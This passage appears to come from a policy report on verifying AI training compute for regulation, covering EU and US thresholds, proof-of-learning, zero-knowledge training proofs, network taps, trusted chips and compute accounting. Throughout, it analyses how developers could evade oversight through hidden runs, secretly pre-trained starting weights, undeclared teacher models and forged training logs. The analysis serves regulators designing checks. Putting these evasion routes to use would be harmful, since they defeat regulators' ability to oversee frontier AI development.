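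A company may also have to notify regulators long before it releases a model. In its transitional guidance, the European Commission expects notice from companies that train a model with a view to placing it on the market. Two companies could therefore start identical runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, one for sale and one for research, and on the usual reading only the first would have to notify. Regulators could not tell the two runs apart by measuring the chips or the weights. The second company might also decide later to release its model, especially if it turns out well.

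The American laws depend less on release. A company becomes a frontier developer in California by starting a large enough run, whatever it plans to do with the model. But the transparency report isn't due until deployment, so the company can lawfully use a model internally for a year without publishing anything about it. The state would receive at most quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. New York's law will leave the same gap. Ziosi and others, in a Carnegie report, describe AI that fully automates AI research as a challenge California has yet to meet, and much of that research would use unreleased models.

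### One project, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 11.7 trillion tokens. By the formula given earlier, pre-training takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.17 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of the training data comes from an unreleased teacher with 200 billion parameters, which itself took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The teacher generates six trillion tokens, and the developer keeps a tenth of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this step comes to:

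2 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The other figures in the table are invented but plausible. All are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the European threshold is 10.

| Work | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | – | – | 0.5 |
| Discarded branch | – | – | 1.5 |
| Main pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Recomputation | – | – | 0.7 |
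| Reinforcement learning | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Generating data with the teacher | – | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 20.0 |
| Total | 8.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 |

The model is below the threshold on the first count, slightly above it on the second and at more than three times the threshold on the third. Small changes in the facts can also move the model across the threshold. If the teacher had supplied its probabilities for each possible next token instead of finished text, Erben and colleagues would also count the teacher's computation, which would raise their total to 10.5 if the amount of computation stayed the same. If the developer published the generated data, the Commission's total would apparently fall to 8.1. If the teacher were another company's open model, Casper and colleagues would leave out its training, and their total would fall to 13.2.

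Estimation adds more doubt, because the European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

### Telling a lawful gap from concealment

This developer might send no notice for several reasons, which deserve different responses. If it published the generated data and kept the teacher model for research, it has probably complied with current law, even though the project used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the Commission received no notice. The remedy in that case is to change the rules.

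The developer might instead have counted only the tokens it kept, which gives 8.3 × 10^24. That contradicts the guidelines, but a developer could argue in good faith that a court would read the Act differently. Calculating 10.5 × 10^24, realising that a notice was due and keeping quiet would be concealment, as would describing the teacher as a research model while preparing to sell it.

These cases all look the same from outside, because the Commission receives no notice in any of them. The differences are mostly in what the developer wrote down at the time. The European Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and the itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose would also list every exemption claimed. Neither helps much if a developer that puts itself below the threshold never has to show anyone its calculations. Regulators could require the itemised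 report whenever the broadest count passes 10^25 FLOP, and keep the heavier duties for models that pass it on the official count. The developer in the example would then have to disclose the teacher model and explain why it left that model out. Developers would object to the extra paperwork, with some justification, but few companies run projects of this size.

Because of this ambiguity, an inspector who discovers a large run still has to investigate whether it should have been reported. Evidence that a cluster performed an unreported 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be consistent with a hidden commercial model, a research model that is arguably exempt, or a very large weather simulation.

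## What a proof of training establishes

Once a developer has declared a run, the verifier can test the declared model, dataset, number of chips and total computation. The weakest test is a one-minute calculation, and the strongest is a cryptographic proof that nobody has yet produced for a large model. All the tests check whether the declaration is correct, which Baker and colleagues label subgoal 1.A.

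### Comparing two estimates

Suppose a developer declares that model A has 250 billion parameters and was trained on 13.3 trillion tokens, using 16,384 H100s for 35 days at 40% utilisation. The parameter formula and the hardware formula both give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the declaration is at least internally consistent.

That agreement is weak evidence, because the verifier has to tolerate gaps of up to a factor of two even from honest developers, and a developer that falsifies all its figures consistently will pass. The comparison is still worth doing first, since it takes very little effort and shows which declarations deserve a closer look.

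### Re-running part of the training

Better evidence comes from the training itself. A run consists of many thousands of steps, each of which uses a batch of data to adjust the weights slightly. Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Anyone with a checkpoint, the data that came next and the training settings can repeat the following steps and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

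In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and others proposed in 2021, the trainer keeps a log of checkpoints, data and settings, and the verifier repeats some of the logged steps (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*). Its original purpose was to settle ownership disputes, since a thief would have the final weights but no training log. A regulator could use the same log to see how much computation went into the model.

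The repeated steps never match the log exactly. Chips round their results, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, and chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, with a tolerance loose enough to pass honest trainers but tight enough to reject false logs. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can formally prove the scheme secure without a better mathematical account of these rounding differences. Researchers have forged logs that passed the original checks. The 2026 systems make this harder by requiring the trainer to commit to each step as it happens, before learning which steps the verifier will check.

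Repeating a whole run also takes as much computing as the original run, so a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing as all of them together. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that needs less computing and that a verifier can apply to every part of a transcript. A language model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training goes on. The verifier takes 1% of the data that the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints and measures how well various checkpoints predict it. If the transcript is true, the advantage should peak at the later of those two checkpoints.

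Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They found the same pattern in published models of up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. They also derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a digest of the dataset. Changing one bit of the data would change the whole order, so it is hard to train a model first and invent a matching dataset later.

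The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run, not counting any suspicious segments that the verifier repeats. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 21 hours on the cluster that Meta used, which a regulator could probably pay for.

The test is much better at finding missing data than extra data. When the experimenters secretly left out part of the data for a segment, a 1% sample was enough to estimate well how much was missing. But a verifier cannot test a checkpoint on text it doesn't know about. Adding 50% more data to one segment moved the weights far enough for the verifier to notice, but modest additions to a few segments would go unnoticed. An undeclared run poses the same problem on a larger scale.

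The verifier also has to see the training data and the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data depends on the model, so nobody can set it in advance. Choi and colleagues call their methods an opening proposal and don't claim provable security.

### A zero-knowledge design

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to hand over those secrets, because it would convince the verifier that a statement about the run is true without revealing anything else. But these proofs have been slow to produce. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run this way would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

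Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that this overhead comes from how earlier systems worked. Those systems converted the model's arithmetic into a form suited to cryptography and proved all of it. In their June 2026 design, the developer's own chips repeat a chosen step outside the proof, and the proof checks only a random sample of the results, with 4,605 entries for each large matrix multiplication. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. Peigné and colleagues estimate that this cuts the work by a factor of roughly 100,000. They have not built the system, and nearly all their overhead figures are estimates.

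The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short digest of some data. Any change to the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. To commit to a large dataset, the developer hashes each piece, then hashes the results together in pairs until one digest, called the root, remains. The developer can later prove that a piece was in the dataset by revealing it along with the hashes on the path up to the root, about 30 for a dataset of a billion pieces.

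#### Before training

The developer fixes a training specification, a dataset and the model's starting weights. The specification describes one complete training step, including the model's layers, the number formats, the batch size, the random seed and the way the chips exchange results. The developer also chooses a ceiling on total computation. It then publishes one digest of everything:

commitment = H( H(specification) ‖ root(starting weights) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ H(ceiling) )

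Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two items. The ceiling can be public, while the specification, weights and data stay private.

So far, the commitment only states what the developer intends to do. To tie it to real machines, the auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the developer runs one full training step on them. The developer then proves that the items belong to the committed dataset, that the step began from the committed weights and followed the specification, and that the resulting weights are the first entry in the record of the run. The developer cannot prepare this step in advance, because the auditor chooses the items only after the developer has published the commitment. The proof does not show where the starting weights came from.

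#### During training

At every step, the developer's chips compute digests of six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model. The developer publishes these digests, and each entry in the record includes a digest of the previous entry. Changing an old entry would therefore invalidate every entry after it.

All of these digests come from the developer, who could in principle invent a consistent record of computation that never happened. The network taps provide independent evidence. A large run spreads over many servers, which exchange results at every step, and the auditor attaches a passive device to the cables between them that computes its own digests of the traffic. When the auditor later asks about a result that passed over a cable, the developer's record must match the tap's.

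A cheaper version replaces the auditor's own devices with programmable network cards that run signed software. It is easier to install on existing clusters but gives less protection if somebody has tampered with the cards. Neither version can monitor traffic between chips inside the same server. The taps have to cover every link between the servers in the declared run, which is a smaller task than covering a whole data centre.

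#### Random checks

Before training starts, the auditor picks a secret random number and publishes a digest of it. After the run, the auditor signs the finished record so that nobody can change it, and only then reveals the number, which determines which steps, layers and entries the auditor will check. The developer can't know the selection during training, and the published digest stops the auditor from changing it afterwards.

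For each selected step, the developer loads the weights from that moment, repeats the step and uses the results to build a proof. The proof shows that the sampled values match the published digests and follow from one another by the arithmetic in the specification. The proof is about 200 kilobytes, and the auditor can check it in milliseconds on a laptop without seeing the model or the data.

How much this catches depends on how many steps are false. If 1% of them are, then 1,000 random checks miss every one with probability

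(1 − 0.01)^1000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^-5,

or about one in 23,000. The same formula gives much worse odds for smaller violations. For a run of 100,000 steps:

| False steps | Share of the run | Chance that 1,000 checks miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.0043% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 0.67% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 99% |

Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as good enough for detection, without the near-certainty people associate with cryptography. One ordinary step in 100,000 adds almost nothing to a run's total computation, though a false step could still change the model.

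#### The running total

Each proof about a step also carries a count of the computation so far:

total(t) = total(t − 1) + FLOP in step t, with total(t) ≤ ceiling

Suppose Llama 3.1 405B took 100,000 equal training steps of 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP each, and Meta had committed to a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. Meta could not have produced a valid proof for any step after about step 26,300. A developer cannot raise the ceiling during training without breaking the commitment.

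The count comes from the specification, not from a meter on the chips. It is therefore only as good as the evidence that the developer followed the specification, and here the design does well. If the real model is larger than the declared one, its weights don't fit the committed shape. If the run has more steps than the record, the taps register more rounds of traffic than the record has entries. Extra data shows up because the sampled batches contain items that aren't in the committed dataset. For a developer that trains on α times the declared amount of data, Q random checks detect it with probability

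1 − α^(−Q).

The developer that declared model C at 9 × 10^24 FLOP really used 4 × 10^25. If the whole difference was extra data, α is about 4.4, and four random checks would expose the lie 99.7% of the time. If the data were inflated by only 10%, the auditor would need 49 checks for a 99% chance of catching it.

### What it would cost and what is missing

Peigné and colleagues estimate the costs for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million:

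| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the computation exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters |
| Computing digests during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Answering the auditor's checks | About 0.3% | Estimate |
| Total | About 2–10% | Estimate |

Most of the overhead comes from making the computation repeatable. Proofs about exact values require the chips to add numbers in the same order every time, which slows them down. On eight H100s, the slowdown was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192 tokens. It would presumably be higher for longer texts. Some large runs also split single operations across several chips, and there is no fast, repeatable software for doing that yet.

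The 0.3% for answering checks pays for ten proofs of complete steps and about 10,600 proofs of smaller pieces. Proving one complete step takes about seven hours on 1,024 chips and costs about $14,000. Proving 1,000 of them would cost $14 million, which is 14% of the training budget and more than everything else in the table combined. The auditor can therefore have both the low price and the one-in-23,000 chance of a miss only by checking most of the selected steps partially, which leaves some chance of overlooking an error inside a selected step. Checking only the amount of computation costs far less, between $15,000 and $25,000 according to Peigné and colleagues.

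Storage could also be difficult. One copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a cluster of this size, but keeping all 100,000 would take 81 petabytes. To answer questions about the whole run after it ends, the developer would have to either keep the weights from every step or recreate them exactly from occasional checkpoints. If it couldn't recreate a selected step, it would fail the audit.

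Peigné and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, in mid-2029, sooner than the six to ten years they expect for special verification chips. They list thirteen open problems, and the estimate depends on solving several of them at once.

The riskiest open problem is proving backpropagation, the part of a training step that works out how much each weight contributed to the error. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the number formats that chips use. The initial target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If that turned out to be impossible, Peigné and colleagues would have to redesign the system. Another open problem is matching the bytes on the network cables to the results they represent, because the standard communication software has no stable, documented format for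 them.

Honest developers could also fail. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without warning, and Peigné and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. If each error affected a different step, a random selection of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would include between one and ten of them. Auditors don't yet have a way to distinguish these errors from tampering.

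The largest gap is that the design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, such as DeepSeek-V3. Peigné and colleagues think these can be added without changing the basic design. That may be right, but much of today's most advanced training falls into at least one of these categories.

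### What researchers have built so far

Two systems from the autumn of 2026 exist as working software, though neither does everything in the June design.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that records a training run as it happens. They wanted to help researchers trust each other's published results, but the same record would be useful to a regulator. Before and after each step, a program on the trainer's machines stores fingerprints of the weights, the data and the optimiser (the part of the software that decides how far to move each weight). The end of one step must match the start of the next. Once the trainer has committed to a step, a random draw decides whether the program replays it. In the experiments, it replayed 1% of steps.

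Storing all the weights at every step would be far too slow, so the program records a fingerprint of them instead. The fingerprint consists of the weights' projections onto a small number of fixed directions, which constrain the weights much as a few shadows constrain the shape of an object. Liu and Sharma prove that a change which leaves the fingerprint intact must alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch in a replay. They also tried to defeat the fingerprint by training a model specifically to keep it the same, and the system still detected every meaningful change to the model's behaviour.

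They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the system, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. It clearly improves on the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues, which was poor at detecting additions. However, the tampering in these experiments was spread evenly over the run, and replaying 1% of a run would usually miss a single false step.

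The slowdown of up to 19%, measured on a model 200 times smaller than the one Peigné and colleagues had in mind, is about twice the top of their estimated range. The two systems work differently, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but it is a reason to treat their single-digit figure with some caution until somebody measures the slowdown on a large cluster.

The main weakness is that the fast version of the system relies on a program that runs on the trainer's own machines, with its secret keys hidden by obfuscation (scrambling the code so that people can't easily read or change it). Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't break the obfuscation. That seems fine for a public leaderboard of research models, but a company with billions of dollars at stake could put a lot of effort into breaking it. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses zero-knowledge proofs instead, but the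 speeds they report are for the obfuscated program.

The other system, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), proves a fact about the finished model, although the "PoT" in its name stands for proof of training. The developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses some text. The developer proves how well the committed model predicts that text, or how it scores on another agreed measure, without revealing the weights. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to it.

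Liang and colleagues leave out the training process because proving it is so slow. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with about 10 million parameters, so proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The proofs in *zkLLMPoT* take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor can check them in less than half a second. Liang and colleagues calculated these times for 512 tokens of text by adding up separate measurements of the model's main operations on synthetic data, so a complete proof of a real model might take longer.

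A regulator could use such a proof to confirm that a developer hasn't swapped in a weaker model for testing. It might also show that a model performs suspiciously well for the amount of computation its developer declared. But two models can get the same score after very different amounts of training, so the proof doesn't establish a limit on the FLOP used to train either one.

### The exact claim

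Of these methods, only the June 2026 design aims to prove a limit on computation while keeping the model secret. Suppose it works as intended and the developer of model A passes every check. The auditor can then conclude, with a small and calculable chance of error, that the servers behind the taps ran the computation in the commitment and that the total stayed under the ceiling.

That conclusion applies only to the run that the developer committed to in advance and the servers whose cables the auditor tapped. The total covers only the steps in the specification, so a regulator would still have to add anything else that the law counts, such as later reinforcement learning or generating private training data. An upper limit is most useful to a developer that wants to show it stayed below a threshold, since a developer that admits to exceeding the threshold has to meet the duties anyway.

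In plain words, the proof supports this statement: this run, on this cluster, used at most this much computation.

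## Why proofs about declared runs cannot rule out another run

If a developer proves everything it declared about models A and B, it has shown that two runs with certain properties took place. To comply with the law, it must also have made no undeclared third run above the threshold, and proofs about the first two runs can't show that. Similarly, shop receipts show what somebody bought but can't show that they bought nothing else.

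A developer can prove that any number of runs took place without proving that there were no others. In the security appendix to their June 2026 design, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe what they prove as conformance to a declared run. The ways of exceeding the compute ceiling that they guard against, such as using a larger model or extra data, all happen inside that run.

### Two developers with the same paperwork

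The argument below is a reconstruction. Several papers state its conclusion or use parts of it, but none sets it out in this form.

Compare two cases. In the honest case, a developer trains models A and B, declares both truthfully and trains nothing else. In the hidden-run case, it trains A and B in exactly the same way and makes the same declaration, but it also trains model C on other chips. The argument has three premises:

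1. The verifier sees only what the developer submits, including its answers to questions about the declared runs.
2. The hidden run changes nothing in the declared runs.
3. The verifier must accept an honest developer that made the declared runs, with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate.

Because the hidden run changes nothing in A and B, the submissions are identical in the two cases. The verifier has nothing else to go on, so

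P(accept | hidden run) = P(accept | honest) ≥ 1 − ε.

The verifier therefore rejects the developer with the hidden run with probability at most ε. If ε is 1%, that developer passes at least 99% of the time, and any rejection is an error that was equally likely for the honest developer. Choosing the questions at random doesn't change this. Every question is about A or B, so the developer with the hidden run can answer them all truthfully.

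To catch 90% of hidden runs by being stricter about the submissions, a regulator would also have to reject 90% of the honest developers with the same declared runs. The proofs shouldn't change its estimate of the chance of a hidden run either. If that estimate was 10% beforehand, it should still be 10% after every check has passed, because a pass is equally likely whether or not there is a hidden run.

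Under a voluntary scheme, honest companies may well be more willing to submit to checks. But the evidence of honesty then comes from a company's willingness rather than from the proofs, and a law that makes the proofs compulsory would remove most of that evidence.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that responsible companies publish hashed records of their large training runs, but concedes that this would not prove they "hadn't also trained undisclosed models". Baker and colleagues write that a verifier can skip or simplify some of their four subgoals if it only wants to confirm what a developer did, but not if it wants to know what the developer didn't do.

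The premise that the verifier accepts honest developers is also a standard requirement. Shavit's definition of a protocol for checking training records requires it to accept true records with high probability. In the June 2026 design, an honest developer has a negligible chance of failing, provided that its chips reproduce their results exactly.

### Testing the premises

If all of the argument's premises hold, a verifier cannot detect a hidden run. Detection may be possible if any premise is false, so it matters how realistic the premises are.

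In practice, a hidden run might leave some trace in the declared ones, for example by taking engineers away from them and delaying a few steps, but small traces make little difference. Let δ be the most that such traces could change the probability of any verdict. The verifier then rejects the developer with the hidden run with probability at most ε + δ, which is 6% if ε is 1% and δ is 5%. Shavit assumes an adversary that breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Such a developer would try to keep δ small by making its declared runs look ordinary.

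The verifier often has evidence beyond the developer's submissions, contrary to the premise. Employees talk, cloud companies keep records and data centres use a lot of power. Even the June 2026 design includes some independent evidence from the auditor's network taps, but C ran on a cluster without taps, so they register the same traffic with or without C. Outside evidence only helps if it would differ between the honest case and the hidden-run case. A satellite picture of the declared data centre probably wouldn't differ, but one showing a second data centre that the developer never mentioned might.

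A hidden run would affect the declared runs if they had to compete for the same chips. Suppose the developer has a single cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, A takes about 35 days and B about 53, which leaves 277 days of the year. C needs about 71 days, so it could fit into the remaining time almost four times without affecting A or B. The verifier could rule out C only if the declared work filled the cluster and the verifier was confident that the developer had no other chips.

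Under those conditions, proofs about declared runs become much more useful, because they stop the developer from filling its schedule with work it never did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could then prove that it had not carried out a run above the threshold. The developer would verify all the work its data centres had done, show that none of it contributed to such a run, and show that the total matched the data centres' capacity. Shavit likewise proposes to prove that a run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did.

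Some tests of declared runs also depend on the developer having no hidden chips. A developer with enough spare computing power might be able to forge a training record that survives partial re-running. Shavit thinks some developers would pay double the cost of a run to avoid detection. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the computing available for forgery by accounting for all of the developer's chips, but a hidden cluster would defeat that limit. Cryptographic proofs are less vulnerable to this, because forging one would take far more computing than any cluster could supply.

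The last premise, that the verifier must accept honest developers, is partly a policy choice. A regulator could reject every declaration that leaves chip time unexplained. The developer with 277 unexplained days would then fail even if it had trained only A and B. This rule would be harsh, but there is a case for it, because the developer is best placed to keep records of its own chips.

However, this rule can't separate the two developers by itself, because both fail if they submit the same papers. It helps only if the honest developer can then produce something that the other can't, such as trustworthy evidence that its chips stood idle. That evidence has to come from an outside observer or from a complete count of the chips and their time. Dropping the premise about honest developers shifts the consequences of doubt from the public to the developer, which may be a good idea, but the verifier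 still can't find C unless one of the other two premises is false.

### Starting weights with a hidden past

So far, C has been unrelated to the declared models. Hidden training can also contribute to a declared model, for example through its initial weights.

Suppose a developer secretly uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model. It then declares a new run with a ceiling of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, commits to the trained weights as the starting point, and trains for another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Every proof about the declared run correctly passes, because that run stayed under its ceiling. But the model took 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than twice the European threshold. The auditor sees only a digest of the starting weights and cannot tell from it whether they were trained or random.

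Shavit considers a version of this in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, claiming that each started from fresh random weights when it actually started from the previous one's final weights. The remedy is to make every run start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. The verifier can then run the generator on the same seed and check that its output matches the run's starting weights. If the weights must stay secret, the developer could in principle prove the match in zero knowledge.

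A developer can't get around this by searching for a seed that produces its trained weights. A 256-bit seed allows at most 2^256 starting points. A model with 250 billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(4 × 10^12) possible settings, so the chance that any seed produces a particular set of trained weights is effectively zero.

The June 2026 design doesn't yet check where the starting weights came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that to a later upgrade, V8, which still needs public information about how each run was initialised, exact definitions of the initialisation methods, a standard way of turning weights into bytes, rules for converting between number formats, and a specification for drawing random numbers from a normal distribution. This work is tedious, but none of it looks as risky as proving backpropagation, which they haven't yet solved.

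A bigger difficulty is that many legitimate runs don't start from random weights. Fine-tuning and updates to a model already on sale both start from a trained model. A workable rule would have to accept either a verified random start or the final weights of another recorded run.

Petrie and colleagues propose something like this for chips with a built-in monitoring processor. Each processor would issue a signed "receipt" for the computation behind every intermediate result and send it with that result to the next processor. A verifier could follow the receipts back to the random starting point and add up the FLOP along the way. In the example, the receipts would lead back only to a set of weights that were not random and had no receipts of their own, leaving 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP unaccounted for. Companies that build on somebody else's open model would need different treatment. A verifier could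 confirm that the starting weights match the published file, but it might have to rely on an estimate of the computation behind them.

These rules would stop a developer from presenting weights from earlier training as a fresh start, but they would not reveal C if no declared model started from C's weights.

### Training data from an undeclared model

A hidden model can also contribute to a declared one by writing its training data. In the earlier example, a teacher model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train generated text for a student. If the developer never mentions the teacher, a proof about the student can still establish that the sampled batches came from the committed dataset, but not who or what wrote the text, and it won't include the teacher's 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

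Here the hidden run does affect the declared one, so the honest developer in the comparison must be one that obtained exactly the same text in another way, perhaps by buying it from a company that had its own model. Both developers would have the same dataset and the same proof, so a verifier that sees only the proof has to treat them alike.

This is harder to fix than the problem with starting weights. Innocent starting weights are random, and a verifier can regenerate them from a seed. But innocent training data can be almost any text, and text from a strong model can pass for text from many other sources, so the verifier has to investigate where the data came from.

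Baker and colleagues suggest that developers trace a random sample of their data. For each item, the developer could show where it appears in a large public dataset, get the supplier to confirm the sale or, for synthetic data, hand over the program that generated it. If that program included the teacher, the verifier would learn that the teacher existed and could ask how the developer had trained it.

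They also describe how each of these could fail. Somebody may have planted material in the public dataset, a supplier may be colluding with the developer, and synthetic data may need its own audit. Accepting only public datasets above a certain age would make planting impractical, but models would get worse without recent text. A verifier could also compare a dataset's statistics with those of ordinary text. This comparison may become less informative as developers use more synthetic data, and a developer that legally used another company's model could fail it.

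The proof would be more helpful for a model that takes part in the run. In reinforcement learning, developers sometimes train a separate reward model to score the main model's answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to give each reward model its own commitment, which the main run's specification would refer to. Leaving out the reward model would be difficult, because the training steps depend on its scores and the auditor would find scores with no source in the specification. When a teacher finishes its work before the run begins, the run uses only the text it produced. The developer could refer to the teacher's commitment in the same way, but the proof wouldn't require it.

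Petrie and colleagues include this among their open problems, describing it as computation that enters a run disguised as training data, and they think it is probably solvable. That seems reasonable if the teacher ran on monitored chips, since those chips would have issued receipts for its work too. For text from anywhere else, a verifier will probably still have to rely on what the supplier says about it.

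### Would stronger tools change the result?

#### Cryptography

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch an upgrade to their design that would prove every training step instead of a random sample. This would make it harder to pass off a false statement about A as true, but the developer hiding C makes no false statement about A, so the argument holds even for a flawless proof system. A system that accepts true proofs more reliably has a smaller ε, which makes the developer with the hidden run even less likely to fail by accident.

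Cryptographers can prove some kinds of absence. For example, someone who has committed to a sorted list can prove that a particular item isn't on it. But the developer writes the list of declared runs, so proving that a run isn't on the list doesn't show that it never happened.

Baker and colleagues mention a more promising idea, in which a verifier could perhaps send a cluster enough data to fill its memory and then check that the cluster can return it. Because full memory has no room for another model, passing this check would be evidence that the cluster held no other model at that moment. The verifier could only check clusters it already knows about.

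#### Public ledgers

In the June 2026 design, the developer posts its commitment and the digests from each step to a public ledger, a list of entries that anyone can read and nobody can secretly change. Once a run is on the ledger, the developer can't backdate it, alter it or later pretend it never happened. These protections don't cover a run the developer never enters. Shavit still thinks companies should start publishing hashed records, because it would show the technique works and help establish an industry standard.

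A ledger would do more if developers needed an entry to use their models. Baker and colleagues list, among other checks, that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. If cloud companies refused to run a model for the public unless it matched a ledger entry, the developer would have trouble selling access to C, and a verifier that inspected the models on sale would not have to rely only on the developer's submissions.

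The added assumption, that C is in use somewhere the verifier can see, may be false. A company could keep the model for its own research, or use it only to generate training data, and never need to show anyone an entry.

#### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware changes more, because the chips keep a record that the developer doesn't write. In Shavit's proposed system, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments and stores a digest of each copy where only the firmware can write. An inspector who later finds a digest from C can ask for the matching training record, and the records for A and B won't match.

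This burdens even honest developers. A digest doesn't reveal whether it came from a large run or a small one, so to rule out a large run, the developer has to keep records of every training run on the chips that inspectors sample, including runs far below the threshold.

Petrie and colleagues go further and propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with its own monitoring processor. Trying to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys the processor uses to sign receipts. They say a particular set of these devices could show that nobody had ever used it to train a model above a given threshold.

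A developer might still try to withhold some of the certificates its chips issue. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 57 and the developer hands over 56, one is missing. Alternatively, a chip could limit its own functions until the verifier confirmed receiving the latest certificate.

These designs assume the hardware resists tampering. According to Shavit, security specialists generally believe that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so inspectors would also have to examine a sample of chips for damage. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to circumvent chip-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

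They also assume that the verifier's set of chips includes the ones that trained C. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features. Regulators would also have to exempt some newer chips from monitoring unless they could reliably tell training from other work that uses the same hardware, such as climate modeling. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor, and a developer that wanted to hide C would train it on the others.

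Petrie and colleagues accept that sealed chips can't reveal a secret data centre full of ordinary chips, so they expect an international body would have to monitor the factories that make advanced chips and keep a register of all powerful chips.

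## Accounting for every chip-hour

A chip can do only a limited amount of work in a year. If a verifier knows which chips a developer has, it can check for a hidden run by adding up everything those chips did:

capacity of the known chips = declared workloads + idle time + unexplained remainder

If the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a training run above the threshold, no such run took place on those chips. This method, called compute accounting, is the most direct answer to the problem of model C, because training C must have used chip-hours. It can't detect runs on chips missing from the verifier's list.

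Baker and colleagues think computation is easier to account for than the other things AI developers need. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that a verifier would struggle to keep track of them.

### How small the remainder has to be

Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. In a year they can do

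10^5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 s) ≈ 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy all the chips for about 29 days, or 8% of the year. If the verifier can account for all but 6% of the year's chip-time, the remainder could hold a run of 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the American thresholds but more than seven times the European one. Model C, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would fit within it. The detection floor, the smallest undeclared run that the regime would probably find, is therefore far too high for the EU's purposes.

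The same percentage hides more as the developer grows:

| Chips | Capacity per year | 6% of capacity | Remainder that rules out a 10^26 run | Remainder that rules out a 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Under 48% | Under 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.26 × 10^27 | 7.6 × 10^25 | Under 7.9% | Under 0.79% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.26 × 10^28 | 7.6 × 10^26 | Under 0.79% | Under 0.079% |

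So the accounts have to be most precise at the largest companies, which also have the most chips and the most varied work to account for.

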